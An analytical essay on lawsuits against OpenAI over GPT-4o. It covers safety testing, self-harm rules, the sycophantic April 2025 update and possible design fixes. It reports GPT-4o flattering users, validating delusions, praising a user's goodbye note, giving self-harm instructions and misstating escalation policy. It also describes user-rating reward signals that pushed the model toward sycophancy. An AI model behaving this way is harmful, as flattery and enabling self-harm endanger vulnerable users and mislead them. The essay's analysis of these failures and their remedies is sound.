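More time for these tests would probably not have helped Zane Shamblin or Allan Brooks, because none of the tests involved a distressed person talking to the model for weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety report from that August, lists tests of hacking, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. The persuasion tests, the only ones on which GPT-4o scored above "low" risk, measured how far it could shift people's political opinions.

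The lawyers also write that OpenAI compressed months of testing into that week. But more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, starting about ten weeks before the launch and continuing for six weeks after it. They covered self-harm, among many other subjects. The later phases involved conversations of several turns, which weakens the lawyers' suggestion that OpenAI tested GPT-4o only with single questions. However, the system card gives no results for long conversations about suicide, and a conversation of a few turns is much shorter than Shamblin's, which lasted four and a half hours.

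The lawyers claim that top safety researchers "resigned in protest". Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on long-term risks, did resign within days of the launch, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about OpenAI's priorities in general, and the Post quotes nothing from him about sycophancy.

### Warnings about emotional dependence

The system card contains a warning that is more useful to the plaintiffs. Some testers had written to GPT-4o as if they had a bond with it, in messages such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI called these cases benign but thought they needed more study. It wrote that such relationships might reduce people's need for human company, which could help lonely users but affect healthy relationships. It also warned that a model that remembers key details about its users creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

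OpenAI published this three months after the launch, so it doesn't prove what the company knew on launch day. But it came eight months before OpenAI expanded persistent memory, and before any of the seven people came to harm. The company did follow up with the MIT study of emotional use.

Some employees had worried about vulnerable users much earlier. The New York Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a 2020 debate about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, asked OpenAI's model about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it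 was foreseen".

Krueger had tested a much older model, and OpenAI can argue that it could not have predicted GPT-4o's behavior from a general worry in 2020. More specific warnings came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. These claims closely resemble what Jacob Irwin and Brooks believed by that May. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, but at the time OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of psychological distress.

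### Changes to the rules on self-harm

OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec, its written rules for its models, in May 2024, days before it launched GPT-4o. Adam Raine's parents allege in their amended complaint that OpenAI weakened its rules twice. They say that guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, whereas the 2024 version directed it not to "change or quit the conversation". They allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and only required ChatGPT to take care in risky situations.

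The instruction not to quit the conversation is in the published Model Spec, so OpenAI can't dispute it. But the same passage required ChatGPT to provide crisis resources and encourage people to seek support, and the 2025 version still forbade it to encourage or enable self-harm. The changes help explain why ChatGPT kept talking, but it broke those rules when it praised Shamblin's goodbye note and gave Amaurie Lacey instructions.

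### The April 2025 update

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained its failed update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The "reward signals" that scored GPT-4o's responses in training measured qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users liked the answer. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good separately, but the company thinks that together they made the model sycophantic. It had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in an explanation reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

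OpenAI's checks before release failed in several ways. The new version did well in automated tests, but none of the tests that could delay a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it liked it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

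Hill and Valentino-DeVries add details that OpenAI left out. Staff called the new version HH, and users in the trial were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Slack messages should show which account is right, and the plaintiffs' lawyers will ask for them.

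According to the Times report, OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Brooks and Irwin therefore seem to have spent most of May talking to a model that OpenAI's chief executive had already described as too flattering. This helps to answer the objection that Brooks's crisis began after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

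This is the most damaging part of the public record for OpenAI. By 2 May, the company had written that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Shamblin, Lacey and Joshua Enneking died later that spring or summer. OpenAI can reply that it withdrew HH within days, explained its mistake publicly and was still learning how people used ChatGPT. It wrote that a year earlier it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. These points could persuade a jury that the company did not act with malice, but they are a weaker answer to the charge that it was careless to leave GG in place until August without a clear warning.

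The Times report also contains better evidence of motive than the plaintiffs' complaints. By April 2025 the product team treated the rate at which users returned daily or weekly as an important measure of success. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent. That may be true, but a target for daily users can also reward a company for making people dependent on its chatbot.

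In October 2026, eight state attorneys general alleged that OpenAI had rushed from one model to the next without enough safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers. These suits add less than their number suggests because the states use the same lawyers and much of the same text, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out.

### Later safeguards and the end of GPT-4o

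OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025. On 26 August, the day the Raines sued, it posted *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which describes safeguards already in place. ChatGPT suggested breaks in very long sessions, and classifiers blocked some harmful answers. The company admitted that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was. OpenAI had therefore activated some tools to detect and interrupt dangerous chats, but they did not work well enough. The lawyers' allegation that it "chose not to activate" this ability is not quite accurate.

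Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September OpenAI began moving conversations showing signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which the company said followed its safety rules more consistently. Parents could later receive alerts if a teenager seemed to be planning self-harm.

OpenAI took longer to remove GPT-4o. It withdrew the model in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some were so attached to GPT-4o that they tried to build their own copies, according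 to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress. It also reported that answers falling short of the company's standards had become 65 to 80 per cent less common. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users.

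| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Fall in poor answers since August's GPT-5 | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% | 42% |

OpenAI produced the estimates by working with clinicians to describe each kind of distress in detail, then looking for matching conversations. Such conversations are so rare that a small change in method can greatly alter the result. The company also accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

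OpenAI calculated the 65 to 80 per cent fall by comparing its new version of GPT-5 with the version it had released on 15 August, not with GPT-4o, the model in the lawsuits. Clinicians also rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations, and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

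OpenAI's automated tests showed larger gains. On mental health conversations, for example, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27 to 92 per cent. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests make the old model look worse than it is in ordinary use, so they probably exaggerate the improvement.

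Outside researchers also found GPT-5 safer. Nina Vasan directs a Stanford laboratory that worked with the advocacy group Common Sense Media to compare the two models. She told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

### Whether the plaintiffs can use later fixes as evidence

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code prevents a plaintiff from using a safety measure adopted after an injury to prove negligence or other "culpable conduct". Otherwise a company might hesitate to fix a danger for fear that the fix would be treated as an admission of fault.

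The rule does not apply to strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a manufacturer changed the metal in a vehicle's gearbox after a crash, and the California Supreme Court let the injured man tell the jury about the change. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep such evidence out. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court also allowed evidence of warnings that a company added later.

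Whether ChatGPT is a product therefore affects which evidence the jury can hear as well as which claims can proceed. If it is a product, the Shamblins can use GPT-5, the new alerts and GPT-4o's removal to help prove a defect. If only negligence claims remain, they can't use these changes to prove carelessness, but they could probably use them for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if OpenAI denied it. In a trial on both kinds of claim, the judge would have to tell jurors to consider the changes when deciding whether ChatGPT was defective but not whether OpenAI was careless, which is a difficult instruction to follow.

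Section 1151 covers only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI withdrew HH before Shamblin, Lacey and Enneking died, so their families can use the withdrawal to show what OpenAI already knew. Federal courts generally exclude evidence of later fixes even in product cases, so Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate may be unable to use some of this evidence in its separate federal suit.

Even when the jury is allowed to hear about a later fix, that fix may not prove that OpenAI could have made the change earlier. GPT-5 did not exist in May 2025, but OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

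### Ending conversations about self-harm

The plaintiffs want ChatGPT to stop automatically when a user discusses suicide. A classifier would assess the messages, and the system would close the chat and display a crisis line if the risk exceeded some level. OpenAI had the basic technology in 2024. If GPT-4o's voice feature began to speak in an unapproved voice, a classifier detected it and ended the conversation. OpenAI reported that this classifier caught every significant case, but an unapproved voice is far easier to recognise than suicidal intent.

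OpenAI has published no test showing that ending a chat helps the user. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but instructed them not to use it with people who might be about to harm themselves. Ending a chat whenever the system detects a suicide risk could leave a desperate person alone, and false alarms would cut off novelists, students and bereaved relatives.

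A better design would refuse harmful requests without ending the conversation. ChatGPT could refuse to give suicide methods or to praise a goodbye note, stop acting as a companion, and keep asking the person to call someone. There is some evidence that OpenAI can achieve this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training increased safe responses by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rate, and a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would be much less reassuring than one from 60 to 90.

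The same update introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of danger from one chat into the next. They improved safe responses by 39 per cent in tests that spanned several conversations about suicide and self-harm. The summaries could have helped Lacey, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he gave it an innocent reason for his question. Users saw no meaningful difference in ordinary chats, so the loss of quality seems small. The summaries do reduce privacy, because OpenAI has to store notes about a person's suicidal thoughts, although it says it keeps them only for a limited time.

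### Alerting a contact or the emergency services

OpenAI now offers a version of the alerts that the plaintiffs want. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult can nominate a friend or relative, who must accept. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a trained person reviews the situation. If the reviewer agrees that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message without any details of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

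That would have been fast enough for Shamblin, who told ChatGPT about his note and preparations more than three and a half hours before he died. Enneking also described his plan several hours before his death. But both men would have had to sign up in advance, and Shamblin was avoiding his family's calls. OpenAI's announcement included no evidence on how many people enrol or whether the alerts save lives. The feature also covers only self-harm, so it would not have helped with Brooks's delusions.

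A compulsory system would reach more people but would produce many false alarms. Suppose that one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is in real danger. A detector that found 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 799,000 by mistake. Reviewing each case for five minutes would take about 3,200 full-time staff. A company of OpenAI's size could afford that, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

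More human review would also let more strangers read private conversations. Users have already brought a proposed class action over reviews by outside companies, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. People who expect to be reported to their family or the police may stop mentioning suicide, and ChatGPT could then no longer direct them to help.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it sometimes referred threats against other people to the police but did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Enneking had died about three weeks earlier, after ChatGPT told him that escalation to the authorities was usually for "imminent plans with specifics". If the policy was the same that day, ChatGPT wrongly implied that OpenAI might alert the authorities to a suicidal user. OpenAI could have corrected that statement without sending alerts,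 adding staff or reducing users' privacy.

### Checking users' ages

OpenAI's age prediction system uses account details and patterns of use to estimate whether someone is under 18, and gives likely minors a more restricted version of ChatGPT. The company had introduced the system in most markets by January 2026. Of the seven people in the November suits, only Lacey was a minor.

Stricter rules might have prevented ChatGPT's final answers to Lacey, and a linked parental account might have sent an alert. But a parent has to set up the link, and Lacey's family thought ChatGPT was helping him. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how often the system misclassifies a teenager as an adult. An adult misclassified as a teenager can regain full access by submitting a selfie or identity document, but must give up some privacy to do so. The system might also restrict frank conversations that some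 teenagers can't have at home.

### Limiting long sessions

The simplest limit is a reminder to take a break, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. A stricter design could pause the chat after a set number of hours or make the user start a new one. By their lawyers' account, Irwin and Brooks used ChatGPT so heavily that almost any daily cap would have interrupted them. A cap probably wouldn't have helped Lacey, whose last conversation seems to have been fairly short.

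Unlike alerts, a cap needs only a clock or a message counter, so nobody has to read the chats. But it would interrupt many programmers and writers to catch a few people in trouble. It could also stop someone in the middle of a crisis, so it would need an exception for the people it was meant to protect. OpenAI has published no evidence that its break reminders change what vulnerable users do, and people with mania are probably less likely than others to follow a suggestion to rest.

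There is better evidence for making long chats safer than for shortening them. In October 2025 OpenAI reported more than 95 per cent reliability in long, difficult conversations, but it ran the test itself, and Vasan's group still found weaknesses. Starting a new chat also helps less if persistent memory immediately brings back the old beliefs.

### Training the model to flatter less

Training the model to flatter users less is the alternative that best fits the plaintiffs' evidence. OpenAI could have given less weight to users' ratings, tested each version for sycophancy and refused to release one that failed. It adopted the last two measures after April 2025. Unlike alerts, this design does not depend on identifying who is ill, so it creates no false alarms and does not require anyone to read private messages. It would also have applied to Brooks, Irwin and Hannah Madden, whose chats, as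 quoted by their lawyers, would not have triggered a suicide alarm.

There is reasonably good evidence that reducing sycophancy works. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and clinicians rated it better in all three areas they examined. OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reducing sycophancy.

The main drawbacks of a safer design are less warmth and some lost users. People who disliked GPT-5 called it cold and felt they had lost a friend, which can be a real loss for someone isolated. But warmth can be separated from sycophancy to some extent, as when a kind friend says that a theory is wrong. OpenAI has since let users choose a friendlier tone, and Altman said in October 2025 that it had been able to do this because it had "mitigated" the serious mental health problems.

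The plaintiffs can argue that in the last days of April 2025 OpenAI should have gone back to a version older than GG. OpenAI can argue that this would have made ChatGPT worse at mathematics, science and coding for hundreds of millions of people. A jury would need to know how much worse the older version was at these tasks, and how much less sycophantic it was.

### The objection that nobody programs a reply

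OpenAI could argue that none of this amounts to an alternative design in the usual sense because, as the National Law Review points out, nobody programs a particular reply. An engineer could not trace the reply telling Brooks he was not crazy to a specific line of code, the way one could trace a car's failure to a broken bolt.

This is true of individual replies, but the plaintiffs are suing over a tendency, and OpenAI has described how its choices affect that tendency. It acknowledged that a trained model's behaviour depends on which reward signals the company chooses and how heavily it weights each one. Employees decided to add users' ratings and to release HH after testers had objected. They also decided which older version to restore. They could make these choices well or badly without foreseeing any particular sentence.

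The objection is still somewhat persuasive on causation, because a less sycophantic model might, by chance, have given Brooks the same bad answer on the same day. The plaintiffs need to show that such a model would probably have responded to him differently over three weeks.

Experts could test whether the versions behaved differently by giving saved copies of GG, an older version of GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same opening messages from Brooks's chats, running each many times and counting how often it challenged his theory. They could do the same with Shamblin's messages from his last night. The test would be imperfect because a different reply would have led the user to write something different. GPT-4o remained available to outside programmers after February 2026, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. That version may differ from the one Brooks used, so the plaintiffs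 will need OpenAI to have kept the originals.
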